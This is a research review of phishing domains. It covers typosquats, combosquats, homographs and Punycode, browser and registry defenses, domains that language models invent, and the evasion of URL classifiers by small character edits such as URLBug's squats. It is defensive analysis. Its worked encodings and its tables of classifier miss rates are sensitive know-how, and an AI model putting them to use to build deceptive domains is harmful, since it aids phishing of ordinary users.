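Early measurements found typosquatting on a large scale, but little of it was phishing. In *Strider Typo-Patrol* (2006), Wang, Beck and colleagues generated misspellings of popular names, opened each one in a browser, and recorded which other servers the page contacted. They began with the missing-dot versions of 10,000 popular addresses and found that 5,094 were active. They then tried five kinds of typo on the 30 most popular sites, where 71% of the generated names were active, and on 30 frequent phishing targets, where 42% were active.

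Six advertising services supplied the content for about 30% of all the names Wang and colleagues generated. These services offer domain parking, which means they fill an otherwise empty site with advertisements and pay the domain's owner for clicks. A year's registration could cost as little as $7, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a site could cover this with between one visitor every two days and two visitors a day. One squatter owned 18% of the active names in their three scans.

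Moore and Edelman, in *Measuring Typosquatting*, estimated that at least 938,000 typosquats targeted 3,264 .com sites. They visited more than 285,000 of the domains and found that advertisements supported 80% of them.

In *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (2015), Agten, Joosen and colleagues generated 28,179 misspellings of the 500 most popular sites and visited them every day from April to October 2013. Of these names, 17,172 led to a web page, and 13,526 of those hosted content that the researchers classed as malicious on at least one day. Their broad definition of malicious included parked advertisements and pages offering the domain for sale, because the owners were profiting from other people's mistakes. Parked advertisements made up 51% of all page visits and scams 2.4%. The researchers found 131 active malicious typosquats of three banks, but no phishing pages for those banks.

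Someone training a classifier on typosquatted domains has to decide whether a page of advertisements counts as malicious. If it does, most typosquats are malicious. If only phishing and malware count, most are labelled benign, and the classifier would learn to ignore misspellings.

Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues, in *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names* (2014), tested how often a name one edit from another is really a typosquat. They searched the March 2013 list of all 106 million .com domains for names one edit away from any .com site among the world's million most popular, and found about 4.7 million. They then inspected four samples of 1,000 by hand. Most of the names close to a very popular site were true typos, counting misspellings that the brand itself had registered. The share fell to about half for less popular sites. Many of the rest were unrelated businesses with similar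 names.

The study also checked the 4.7 million names against Google's Safe Browsing data from May 2011 to July 2013, which listed 272 of them (0.006%) for phishing. The share for the popular sites was almost the same, at 0.005%. Blocklists miss many phishing pages, so the true numbers were probably higher. Even so, being one letter away from a well-known name was poor evidence of phishing in that period.

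### Combosquats are more common in phishing

Kintis and colleagues searched 468 billion DNS records spanning almost six years, from 2011 to 2016. These records show which domain names computers looked up and which servers they led to. The researchers found 2.7 million domains that combined one of 268 trademarks with other characters, known as combosquats, or roughly 10,000 per trademark. On a typical day, active combosquats outnumbered active typosquats of the same trademarks by almost 100 to 1.

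Only 21,173 of these combosquats (0.8%) appeared in the researchers' collections of blocklists, spam, malware and targeted attacks, though that count leaves out unreported abuse. Almost 60% of the abusive domains stayed in the DNS records for more than 1,000 days. Some were probably harmless for part of that time, because a domain can keep resolving after a security team has seized it or its owner has parked it.

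In *Needle in a Haystack*, Tian, Jan and colleagues (2018) also checked the squatted domains they found for phishing pages. They searched 224.8 million DNS records for five kinds of squat on 702 brands and found 657,663 domains, of which 56% were combosquats and 25% were typosquats. That is about two combosquats per typosquat, far below the hundred to one that Kintis and colleagues found, largely because the two teams counted differently. Tian and colleagues counted a combosquat only if it had a hyphen, so "facebook-story" qualified but "facebookfriends" didn't. They also included very short brands such as "bt", which match many unrelated names.

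The researchers then loaded the pages in a browser and ran a classifier on the screenshots, text and forms. It flagged 1,741 domains, and they manually confirmed that 1,175 of them were phishing, which is 0.2% of all the squats and 0.3% of the live ones. At least a month after discovery, 91.5% of the confirmed domains were on none of the blocklists they checked.

| Study | Squats found | Evidence of abuse |
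|---|---|---|
| Agten and colleagues | 17,172 live typosquats of 500 sites | 13,526 malicious, including pages of advertisements |
| Szurdi and colleagues | 4.7 million .com names one edit from a popular site | 272 in Google's phishing data |
| Kintis and colleagues | 2.7 million combosquats of 268 trademarks | 21,173 in collections of reported abuse |
| Tian and colleagues | 657,663 squats of 702 brands | 1,175 confirmed phishing domains |

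A filter that blocked every name matching these patterns would therefore block hundreds of harmless or merely annoying sites for each phishing page. The ratio could differ in browser traffic, because people visit some squats far more often than others.

Tian and colleagues also checked phishing URLs that users had reported to PhishTank, a public database, for squatting. Of 6,755 URLs, 592 (8.8%) were on combosquats and only three were on typosquats, while 91% used no squatting. The combosquat share is close to the shares of exact brand names in the 2025 and 2026 domain counts from Interisle and from Mashood and Nabeel, but the studies used different brand lists, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

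### The brand in front

Roberts and colleagues, in *You Are Who You Appear to Be* (2019), use the term target embedding for addresses such as `example.com.check7[.]example`, which put the brand's whole domain in front of the attacker's. In their user study, target embedding was more effective at deceiving people who used modern browsers than typosquats, combosquats or look-alike characters were.

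The way browsers display addresses probably helps these URLs deceive users. Tian and colleagues note that mobile browsers often show only the left or right end of a long URL. If the left end is visible, the user sees only the brand's complete domain.

A related trick puts a hyphen where the next dot would be, as in `example.com-offers[.]com`. The registrable domain is com-offers[.]com, and "example" is a subdomain. A rule that searches for "example.com" followed by a dot would miss it, but one that splits the host name correctly and checks each subdomain for brand names would catch both the dot and hyphen versions.

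Searches of registered domains can't find target embedding, because the brand is in a subdomain rather than the registered name. The 4.7 million names in the study by Szurdi and colleagues therefore include no such addresses, and Tian and colleagues ignored subdomains when matching. Roberts and colleagues searched the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, which can list full host names.

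### Lists of protected brands

Defenders look for squats in two main ways, both starting from a list of brands. They can generate likely squats and check which exist, or search newly observed domains for the brands' names.

Generating candidates works well for typos because there are few of them. Exactly 550 valid names made of letters, digits and hyphens are one edit away from "example". Agten and colleagues considered only the mistakes a typist is likely to make, which gave about 56 names per site. Combosquats are much harder to enumerate, since adding exactly eight characters to the end of "example" gives more than 3 trillion possible names.

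The open-source tool dnstwist generates candidates this way. When Tian and colleagues examined it in 2018, it mainly covered typos and bit flips and didn't handle combosquats or changed top-level domains well. They added their own rules for both, then searched existing domains for matches.

Searching for brand names returns false matches when the names are short or are ordinary words. Kintis and colleagues started with the 500 most popular sites in the United States and had to drop more than half of them. "Att" occurs in "attorney", "ikea" in "bikeandride" and "cisco" in "sanfrancisco". Tian and colleagues kept such brands and found the most apparent squats, 39,343, for the media company Vice. Under their rules "voice" would count as a typosquat of "vice" and "rice" as a bit flip. They required a hyphen in combosquats, which avoids matches like "bikeandride" but misses every combosquat that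 runs the words together.

Even a correct match to a brand doesn't show who owns the domain. Companies register misspellings of their own domains to keep squatters from taking them. Agten and colleagues found such registrations for 156 of the 500 sites. The Huffington Post had 57. Bank of America had some, but the other two banks in the sample had none. The string `exmple[.]com` is the same whether a criminal or the brand owns it, so the defender has to look up the owner or check where the address leads.

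Even a long list of popular brands misses most candidate typosquats. Of those that Szurdi and colleagues found, only 6.8% had names close to one of the 10,000 most popular .com sites. Adding smaller brands would cover more of the rest but also increase false alarms. The researchers tested a rule that treats every name one edit away from a site's name as a typosquat. It worked reasonably well for the most popular sites but produced a very large number of false positives for the least popular ones. They reduced these by adding other information, such as a domain's name server and page content.

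Some newer systems try to avoid relying on fixed patterns. PhishReplicant (2023) uses a language model to find new domain names that resemble known phishing domains, so a name can match without containing a brand, but it still needs earlier examples of similar names. DomainLynx (2024) pairs suspicious domains with legitimate ones and uses a large language model to assess the threat. It aims to protect less prominent brands and includes extra components to limit hallucinations.

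### Domains that language models invent

Language models sometimes give a plausible web address that doesn't exist. If the domain is unregistered, a criminal can buy it and wait for people or AI agents to visit the address the model gave them. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) describes a search for such domains and six cases of abuse. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such domains, so it has a commercial interest in its claims about predicting attacks.

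The researchers had an AI agent study 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts asking for pages such as a company's billing portal or payment interface. They gave these prompts to two small commercial models released in April and June 2025, at three randomness settings. The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs. Threat-intelligence systems already listed 13,229 of these as malicious, mostly for malware. Another 809,455 did not lead to a working page.

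Unit 42 says that the dead URLs yielded about 250,000 domains that anyone could register, which seems inconsistent with its own breakdown. Only 10.8% of the dead URLs, about 87,630, had an unregistered domain, while the rest were invented paths or subdomains on registered ones. Each URL has only one registrable domain, so by that count at most about 87,630 domains were available.

The team monitored the unregistered names for new registrations. On 8 March 2026 the models produced 13 URLs on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and used it for a phishing site. Another domain, registered 51 days after the model produced it, offered a malicious Android app in the name of a postal service. Two domains imitating betting companies and one imitating a European bank were registered after gaps of 35 to 45 days.

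These cases show that models and criminals sometimes choose the same names, but not that the criminals got the names from a model. Files on the marketplace phishing site indicated that its author had used an AI coding assistant to build it, but not who or what chose the domain. Unit 42 also doesn't identify any victim who reached the site through a chatbot's answer.

Coincidence is a reasonable alternative explanation. The published patterns include a brand followed by "-login", "business" or "empresas" (Spanish for companies), and people were registering names like these long before chatbots existed. Kintis and colleagues used youtube-login[.]com as an example of a combosquat in 2017. A typical large brand has thousands of registered combosquats, so a watch list of tens of thousands of plausible names should match some by chance. A fair test would compare the watch list with an equally long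 list made by joining brands to common words, but Unit 42 doesn't report one.

Coincidence explains the sixth case in Unit 42's study at least as well as Unit 42's own explanation does. A criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, and Unit 42's models produced the same name 11 months later. Unit 42 says that both models came out before criminals registered the domains in its study, but one of them came out in June 2025, after this domain was registered.

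The watch list could be useful even if attackers never consult a model. There are too many possible combosquats to list in full, and a language model is one way to guess which ones someone might want to register. It is unknown how much better its guesses are than those made from a list of common words.

To a lexical classifier, these domains are ordinary combosquats. Unit 42 stresses that a newly registered domain has no bad reputation, which helps it get past blocklists but makes no difference to a model that reads only the string. The name ending in "-login" contains a common phishing word, but a name ending in "business" is harder to detect because a real bank might well use it for its business customers.

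## What do homograph and internationalized domains do to people and to models?

A homograph domain looks like another domain because it contains homoglyphs, characters that resemble other characters. For example, the digit 0 can replace the letter o, and the Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a in most fonts. A good homograph can deceive even a careful reader because people recognize characters by shape. A lexical classifier works on character codes, which are different for the two a's. It therefore distinguishes domains that differ only in that letter, but the codes don't indicate that the domains look alike.

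In *The Homograph Attack* (2002), Gabrilovich and Gontmakher demonstrated homograph domains by registering a version of microsoft.com with the Russian letters с and о. Most browsers at the time needed an extra program to open such a domain, but today's browsers don't.

### How a non-Latin name becomes Punycode

Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to find the server behind a name. By convention, DNS host names contain only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name (IDN) contains other characters, such as ö or 短, from Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each of more than 150,000 characters in the world's writing systems. Before looking up an IDN, the browser converts each label that contains such characters into Punycode, an encoding that uses only the permitted characters, and adds the prefix xn--.

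A criminal case gives a short worked example. CircleID's *Study by WhoisXML API Explores IDNs, Native-Language Characters, and Homograph Attacks* (2024) describes how the attackers behind the Nitrogen malware offered a fake installer for WinSCP, a file-transfer program, at `wìnscp[.]net`, with an accent on the i. The conversion has three steps:

1. Copy the ordinary letters and add a hyphen, which gives "wnscp-".
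2. Calculate a number that records the missing character and its place. The letter ì is number 236 in Unicode, which is 108 places after 128, the first number outside the ASCII range of basic characters. The five copied letters have six gaps around them, numbered 0 to 5, and ì belongs in gap 1. The number is 108 × 6 + 1 = 649.
3. Write 649 in letters, with a = 0, b = 1 and so on, smallest place first. The second place is worth 35 here, so t (19) and s (18) give 19 + 18 × 35 = 649. A final "a" marks the end.

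The domain therefore appears in the DNS as `xn--wnscp-tsa[.]net`. To decode it, a browser divides 649 by 6. The quotient, 108, identifies the character, and the remainder, 1, gives its position.

The best-known homograph is a .com name made of five Cyrillic letters, аррӏе, which Zheng (2017) registered and described in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*. In Chrome and Firefox, it looked identical to "apple". Its Punycode form is `xn--80ak6aa92e[.]com`. Punycode encodes the letters in order of their Unicode numbers, so "80a" stands for а, "k" for е, "6a" and "a" for the two р's, and "92e" for ӏ.

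### What the model receives

The table compares two IDNs with two homographs that use only ASCII characters. It leaves out the top-level domains.

| | Cyrillic "apple" | Accented "winscp" | Zeros in "google" | "rn" in "microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user may see | `аррӏе` | `wìnscp` | `g00gle` | `rnicrosoft` |
| What the DNS carries | `xn--80ak6aa92e` | `xn--wnscp-tsa` | `g00gle` | `rnicrosoft` |
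| What a character-level model receives | x n - - 8 0 a k 6 a a 9 2 e | x n - - w n s c p - t s a | g 0 0 g l e | r n i c r o s o f t |
| What a token-level model receives, if it splits at punctuation | xn, 80ak6aa92e | xn, wnscp, tsa | g00gle | rnicrosoft |
| Three-character fragments of the real name that survive | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 7 |

In the first column, nothing in the model's input resembles "apple". The edit distance between "apple" and "80ak6aa92e" with its prefix is 12, although a person would see no difference between the displayed names. A character-level network such as the one in *Phishing URL Detection using Bi-LSTM* (2025) receives only a number for each character, which doesn't encode the character's shape. A word-piece tokenizer would split "80ak6aa92e" into shorter fragments, none of which could be "apple".

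A mail filter might instead process the link in its Unicode form, but that doesn't necessarily help. Saxe and Berlin's eXpose replaces unfamiliar characters with x's, so it would convert the Cyrillic name to "xxxxx".

The model can still use the `xn--` prefix, which is easy to learn and doesn't depend on the brand, but legitimate names have it too. Chromium's documentation gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes `xn--bb-eka.at`. The Chinese name of the company Alibaba becomes `xn--tsta8290bfzd`. To a string model, the Alibaba label looks at least as random as the fake Apple one.

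Judging by registrations, domains with the prefix are less likely to be malicious than those without it. ICANN (2026), the organization that coordinates domain names, compared domains with third-party blocklists for October 2023 to September 2025. The lists contained 0.47% of ASCII names and 0.09% of IDNs. Among IDNs in Latin script, which include accented imitations like the WinSCP domain, the figure was 0.26%, still below the ASCII rate.

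The proportions may be quite different in the links a particular filter receives. A company whose staff read only English might see almost no benign IDNs, so the xn-- prefix would be a good reason for suspicion there. Relying on the prefix becomes a problem when someone trains a classifier on popular English-language sites and uses it in Munich or Beijing. Al Faisal put modified URLs, including Punycode names and "g00gle" spellings, in both the training and the test data. If the benign URLs in such a dataset include few IDNs, a model can score well on the Punycode examples just by flagging xn--.

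ASCII homoglyphs have no "xn--" prefix, and the model receives exactly the characters in the name. "G00gle" has two digits in an odd place, which a character-level model can learn to associate with malicious URLs. "Rnicrosoft" gives the model fewer clues because it contains only letters and keeps most of the real name's fragments. To the model it is an ordinary misspelling two edits from the brand. Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, note that a capital I looks like a lower-case l in most sans-serif fonts, so an attacker who owns paypai[.]com can write it in an email as "paypaI". The i becomes visible once the page opens, because browsers convert host names to lower case.

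### Registry rules

A registry, the organization that runs a top-level domain, can refuse deceptive names before anyone uses them. Each registry publishes a table of the characters it accepts. Japan's .jp accepts ASCII letters, digits and hyphens, the two Japanese syllabaries and a set of Chinese characters, so nobody can register "ácm.jp" to imitate acm.jp. The registry of a global domain such as .com can't be so strict. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) counted 97 blocks of Unicode characters that .com accepted in May 2019.

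Many registries also forbid mixing scripts within a label. ICANN's current guidelines call for such restrictions, and according to Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*, the guidelines took effect in April 2025 for registries under contract with ICANN. A ban would block "apple" spelled with a single Cyrillic а, but the label in Zheng's domain uses only one script and would pass. Accented letters such as ì would also pass because they belong to the Latin script.

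Registries sometimes block types of look-alike domain after researchers report them. The Register (2020) covered a change to .com and .net that blocked the types reported by a researcher named Hamilton, who thought attackers had probably used them in highly targeted campaigns.

### Browser display rules

Browsers can display a deceptive domain in its Punycode form, though they can't prevent its registration. In early 2017 they did this mainly for names that mixed scripts, so Zheng's all-Cyrillic name still appeared in its deceptive letters. Zheng reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox that January, and Chrome fixed it in version 58. Firefox's developers declined to fix it at the time, arguing that software couldn't detect such names and that registries and brand owners should deal with them.

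Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes the browser's current rules, which Chrome applies to each label separately. Chrome shows a label in Punycode if it mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters, but allows ASCII letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. A label made entirely of Cyrillic letters that look Latin appears in Punycode under .com, but can appear in Cyrillic under .ru, where readers expect Cyrillic. Chrome also removes accents and replaces look-alike characters in the registrable domain, compares the result with a list of top domains, and shows Punycode for a match such as googlé.com.

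Chrome blocks a page with a full-screen warning if its domain name resembles one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. The comparison with the user's history also covers sites that aren't on any list of famous brands.

Other browsers use different rules. Browser.lol reports that, as of November 2026, Firefox shows Punycode for mixed alphabets and for all-Cyrillic look-alikes on .com, so its developers eventually changed their policy. Safari shows it for alphabets outside its permitted list, such as Cyrillic and Greek. Neither rule would catch `wìnscp[.]net`, and Chrome's would catch it only if the genuine site were on its list or in the user's history.

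Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, tested five desktop and two mobile browsers in versions from January 2015 to April 2020. They treated each browser as a black box, gave it more than 9,000 test names and recorded which ones it displayed in Unicode. Every browser let some imitations through. Punycoder gives the study's results for 1,855 registered homographs: Chrome showed Punycode for 64.1% of them, Safari for 9.7% and Firefox for 6.1%. These figures are more than six years old and are a poor guide to current versions. Hu and colleagues also found that protection can weaken over time, because Chrome had relaxed some rules and let certain homographs back in.

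Hu and colleagues also ran a user study and found that the homographs that got past the browsers remained highly deceptive. Nguyen-Son, Yamada and Kubota (2019) surveyed 2,067 people and found that their ability to recognize homographs varied with the type of homograph. Even a reader who sees Punycode has to know what it means. Nothing in "xn--80ak6aa92e" suggests Apple, and a German user sees similar codes for legitimate sites whenever a program fails to decode them. A password manager is more reliable because it compares the exact domain with the one it has stored, so it won't fill in an Apple password on Zheng's site.

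### Skeletons and pixel counts

Chrome's comparison with top domains relies on what the Unicode standard calls a skeleton. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that maps each confusable character to a standard look-alike. Write m(c) for the look-alike of character c. The skeleton of a name X = x₁x₂…xₙ is then

s(X) = m(x₁) m(x₂) … m(xₙ)

and two names are confusable if s(X) = s(Y). For "ebаy" with a Cyrillic а, the table changes that letter to a Latin a and leaves the rest alone, so the skeleton matches that of the genuine "ebay". A program can calculate the skeletons of all protected names in advance and needs only one lookup for each new name. It restores the very resemblance that Punycode removes, but the program must decode the name first and must have a list of names to protect.

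The method is only as good as its table, which people maintain by hand. Suzuki and colleagues built a second table automatically. They drew 52,457 characters that IDNs may contain as black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, then counted the pixels that differed between each pair:

Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

Here I(i, j) is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one. They discarded characters with fewer than ten black pixels, mostly punctuation and accents, and treated any two of the remaining characters as homoglyphs if Δ was at most 4. This gave 26 look-alikes for the letter e, whereas the Unicode table had three that are allowed in domains.

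Paid online participants tested the threshold by rating pairs of characters from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). The average was 3.57 for pairs that differed by four pixels and 2.57 for pairs that differed by five, so the threshold is in about the right place. But the participants judged isolated characters in a single font, and an accent that is obvious in a large picture of one letter could easily go unnoticed in an address bar.

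Suzuki and colleagues then compared the 955,512 IDNs they found under .com in May 2019 with the 10,000 most popular .com names. They detected 436 homographs with the Unicode table alone and 3,280 with both tables. Many of the characters only in the new table were accented letters. Chrome removes accents before it compares skeletons, so it probably closes much of that gap without a pixel table.

The program compares only names of the same length, letter by letter, so it can't match "rn" with "m". It also flags legitimate names. One of the ten most-visited names it found was `döviz[.]com`, a working Turkish portal whose name means "foreign currency".

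### How common are homographs?

In the earliest measurement, Holgers and colleagues recorded nine days of web traffic from 828 computers in a university computer science department. They generated look-alikes of the 3,425 host names that people had visited, changing up to three characters, and found that 399 of them existed. The recorded traffic included no visits to them. Only 12% of the look-alikes used non-ASCII characters. Most sites showed advertisements, and the few that copied the genuine site were parodies or warnings about homographs. Computer scientists may be unusually cautious, and browsers then had little support for IDNs.

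Criminals were using homograph domains by 2019. Quinkert, Lauinger and colleagues, in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, found almost 3,000 of them in eight months, aimed at technology companies and financial institutions. They checked the sites daily for more than five months and saw several phishing and scam campaigns, including one that promised free shoes. Some campaigns lasted for months. VirusTotal and Google Safe Browsing often missed the domains or listed them days or weeks late.

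Suzuki and colleagues found 3,280 homographs, about half of which had a working web server. Of those 1,647 sites, 693 were parked or for sale, and 178 belonged to brands that redirected visitors to their genuine sites. The most visited was a phishing site imitating Gmail, which had 615,447 lookups in a sample of DNS traffic, almost five times as many as the next.

Google's Safe Browsing list included 13 of the 3,280 (0.4%), about 70 times the share that Szurdi and colleagues found for .com names one edit away from a popular site. The comparison is rough because the studies used lists from different years and Szurdi and colleagues counted only phishing. A larger community blocklist, with entries going back several years, included 242 of them (7.4%).

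Barnett (2023) found 388 internationalized domain names that resembled the main domains of the ten most valuable brands, and 121 appeared to belong to the brands themselves. But brands can't register every look-alike. In *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018) found 1,516 registered look-alikes of popular sites and another 42,671 that were still available.

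Punycoder cites a 2022 study by the internet company Akamai that comes closer to counting visits. Over 32 days, 29,071 devices looked up at least one of 6,670 active homographs, or about four devices per domain.

IDNs made up roughly 0.2% of the phishing domains that blocklists reported under generic top-level domains such as .com from late 2022 to September 2024. This estimate uses figures from CADE's *ICANN publishes Internationalized Domain Names Reputation Block List Analysis*. The lists reported about 1.75 million ASCII names and 2,862 IDNs per quarter. Phishing accounted for 27% of the ASCII reports and 31% of the IDN reports, or about 470,000 ASCII names and 900 IDNs. Homographs must have made up an even smaller share, because the count includes every phishing IDN, whether or not it resembled a brand.

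By comparison, Interisle found a correctly spelled brand name in 8.9% of phishing domains, more than 40 times the IDN share. Typosquats may be as rare as homographs, but the PhishTank sample that Tian and colleagues checked contained only three, too few to tell which is rarer. Blocklists probably undercount homographs, since Quinkert and colleagues found that many were missing or listed late. Even if the lists missed nine out of ten phishing IDNs and no other phishing domains, IDNs would make up only about 2% of all phishing domains.

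## How far do small, valid character edits cut detection?

Two studies of small URL edits found very different effects on detection. In the first, a program altered the URLs of well-known companies' web pages, and the median classifier missed about 41% of the altered URLs, compared with 4% of ordinary phishing URLs. In the second, from 2026, a classifier's detection rate stayed at 98.7% or higher under five kinds of edit. The researchers started from different URLs and may have counted different answers as correct, which explains most of the gap.

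### Editing numbers and editing strings

An attacker can use an edited URL only if it is realizable, and many edits produce URLs that aren't. The name `exam ple[.]com` is invalid because it contains a space. The name `exam.ple[.]com` is valid, but only the owner of ple[.]com can use it. Anyone could register a random string of letters, but that wouldn't help an attacker who needs victims to see a familiar brand.

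Attacks that change just a classifier's measurements avoid these problems only in theory. Suppose a program φ turns a URL u into a list of measurements φ(u), and a model g labels the list. The attack searches for a list x′ that g labels benign. To use it, an attacker needs a URL u′ that they can create and for which φ(u′) = x′. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) discusses this difficulty, known as the inverse mapping problem. Sometimes no such URL exists. For example, the attack could reduce the measured URL length to 20 characters and leave the host name length at 25, but a URL can't be shorter than its host name.

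Shirazi and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2019. *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Each feature had one of three values, for legitimate, suspicious or phishing, and the attack randomly replaced values with ones from known phishing samples. Shirazi and colleagues didn't discuss whether a real site could have the resulting combination of values.

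Gressel and colleagues' own attack is more systematic. It requires knowledge of the classifier's features and their average values, but not of the type of model. It ranks the features by importance and moves the top n towards the values typical of legitimate sites. With every feature rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the change is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + dᵢ × (ε / n) × Σ xⱼ

Here dᵢ is +1 if legitimate sites average higher on feature i and −1 if they average lower, and ε sets the size of the change. Nowroozi, Abhishek and colleagues (2022) also attacked extracted features in *An Adversarial Attack Analysis on Malicious Advertisement URL Detection Framework*. Malicious URLs in their data averaged 63 characters and benign ones 44, so this attack would reduce the length feature.

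When Gressel and colleagues edited lists of numbers, the attack eliminated an average of 94% of detections across four phishing datasets and one financial dataset. They then built 10,000 working phishing pages by adding hidden elements to the HTML, and the attack eliminated an average of 13% of detections. The paper's introduction gives 52%, but its table of results supports 13%. They didn't change the URLs, so the 13% doesn't measure the effect of URL edits.

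How easily edited numbers fool a model is also a poor guide to which models are weakest. Logistic regression was one of the easiest to fool this way, but it lost only 1.4% of its detections on the working pages, the least of the six models. The decision tree took much larger edits to fool, yet it lost 24%, the most.

Yuan and colleagues argue that such attacks make sense when an attacker has broken into a computer that runs its own phishing detector, because the attacker can then change the numbers inside the detector directly and doesn't need a matching URL. But an attacker with that much access could presumably also turn off the warning. When Yuan and colleagues tested easy changes that any phisher could make to a site, detection worsened by 3 to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic changes.

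### Disguises and squats

Researchers who edit real strings run two kinds of test, and papers often call both "adversarial". In a disguise test, they edit a phishing URL that the classifier already detects. The URL is still malicious, so the classifier fails if it now labels it benign. In a squat test, they edit the domain of a legitimate URL so that the new address belongs to somebody else. This changes the correct label to malicious, and the classifier fails if it still labels the URL benign.

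The table shows the same edit, replacing the letter l with the digit 1, in both tests.

| | Disguise test | Squat test |
|---|---|---|
| Before | `hxxp://paypal.com.check7[.]example/login/verify.php?id=4821` | `hxxps://www.example[.]com/login` |
| After | `hxxp://paypa1.com.check7[.]example/login/verify.php?id=4821` | `hxxps://www.examp1e[.]com/login` |
| Length | 57, unchanged | 29, unchanged |
| Dots | 4, unchanged | 2, unchanged |
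| Digits | 5, then 6 | 0, then 1 |
| Correct label | malicious, then malicious | benign, then malicious |

A model that receives only these counts will probably give the same answer before and after the edit in both columns. Because an unchanged answer is right in the disguise test and wrong in the squat test, the same insensitivity to edits can produce a high score on disguises and a low score on squats.

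### How URLBug makes squats

Sabir and colleagues ran a large test of squatted URLs with a program called URLBug. They started with 27,467 legitimate URLs from the sites of the 100 brands that phishers imitated most, such as Netflix, eBay and PayPal. They kept only pages containing a form, since phishers want to copy pages where people enter passwords or card numbers.

URLBug splits each URL into its parts and each part into words. It then changes the domain, the path or the top-level domain, without using the classifier under attack. For edits that add a word, it looks up 20 words related to the brand's name in a language model's vocabulary, or 20 words with similar spelling if the name isn't in the vocabulary.

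The table's last column gives the median miss rate across the 50 classifiers that Sabir and colleagues tested. The squats shown are invented equivalents of the ones they used.

| Edit | Squat of example.com | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a letter, use a look-alike, transpose letters or split the name with a dot | `exmple[.]com`, `examp1e[.]com` | 100% |
| Add, insert, repeat or swap letters, or insert a hyphen | `examplea[.]com`, `exam-ple[.]com` | over 90% |
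| Repeat the whole name | `example-example[.]com` | 87% |
| Add a word to the domain and put the brand or a program-file ending in the path | `example-group[.]com/example` | 71% |
| Change the top-level domain | `example[.]icu` | 61% |
| Make the brand a subdomain of a related word | `example.group[.]com` | 41% |
| Join a related word to the brand | `example-group[.]com` | 38% |

The smallest edits were the hardest to detect. A likely reason is that the classifiers had learned to treat famous brand names as signs of phishing, because phishing URLs in the training data often contain them. A misspelling removes that sign, while adding a word leaves it in place. Results from the earlier version of the study support this explanation. Sabir and colleagues reported there that their URLs evaded 41 classifiers 66% of the time when imitating famous brands and 85% of the time when imitating less popular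 ones such as Wish and Officeworks.

Path edits produced the largest differences between models. LSTMs missed almost none of them, while most other kinds of model missed over 70%. Sabir and colleagues suggest that these edits disturb the usual order of words in a URL. But a careful attacker wouldn't choose the edits tested, because some add a file extension typical of malware, and the replacement top-level domains came from a list of those already associated with abuse.

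The paper's summaries partly conflict. They give a median miss rate of 72% for all domain edits together, but a median above 92% for every type of classifier. They consistently show high miss rates for one-letter edits, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Can an attacker register the results?

URLBug discards URLs with invalid syntax. It also requires the host name to look deceptive, meaning the brand's name must appear in the URL or be a single edit away. It generates squats for one target URL in an average of 23 milliseconds, and it produced 1,742,242 URLs on 34,441 host names.

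Sabir and colleagues checked the names with the registrar GoDaddy and found 87% of them available, at a median price of $11.99 a year. Some names under endings such as .club and .xyz cost $0.99. Only 2% cost more than the median, though manage[.]cloud cost $19,999.99. Popular targets had fewer names left; for example, 347 of the 848 candidates for Netflix were unavailable.

One of the validity rules wrongly excludes domain names that start with a digit. URLBug rejected `2netflix[.]com` because, according to the paper, the URL standard doesn't allow such names, but the internet's rules for host names have allowed them since 1989. One of the paper's example phishing URLs uses `000webhostapp[.]com`, and criminals have registered all-digit names such as `86468[.]wtf`. The mistake slightly weakens the attack by excluding some names that an attacker could register.

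The paper also overstates how many of the unavailable names were already in criminal use. Its abstract says 63.94% of them "were used for malicious purposes", but that figure includes names that the brands had registered to protect themselves and names that were for sale.

The available names had no owner and no web page, so calling them malicious assumes that a buyer would misuse them. That assumption is reasonable for a misspelling of PayPal, but less so for a brand whose name is an ordinary word. The earlier version reports that Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal failed to detect the crafted URLs. They failed because the unregistered domains had no phishing pages to find.

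### Miss rates before and after

The table covers five of the 50 classifiers. The "before" columns give results on ordinary phishing and legitimate URLs. The "after" columns give results on squats and the genuine brand pages used to make them.

| Model | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eXpose, a character network | 1.59% | 37.00% | 1.50% | 48.06% |
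| XGBoost on character n-grams | 1.41% | 39.42% | 1.34% | 46.64% |
| URLNet with characters and words | 2.10% | 42.05% | 1.36% | 37.81% |
| LSTM on characters | 2.14% | 35.94% | 1.66% | 45.23% |
| Random forest on measurements such as length | 4.81% | 85.36% | 2.34% | 28.67% |

Across all 50 classifiers, the median miss rate rose from about 4% before the character edits to about 41% after. XGBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees, was the best of the 50 on ordinary URLs when given n-grams as input, but its miss rate on squats was about average.

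eXpose missed 1.59% of the phishing URLs and 37% of the squats, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of editing, because the squats were made from genuine URLs, not from those phishing URLs. It is fairer to compare each squat with the genuine page it came from. eXpose flagged 63% of the squats and 48% of the genuine pages, so the edits made a URL somewhat more likely to trigger a warning. The random forest flagged 15% of the squats and 29% of the genuine pages, so for that classifier the edits roughly halved the chance of a warning.

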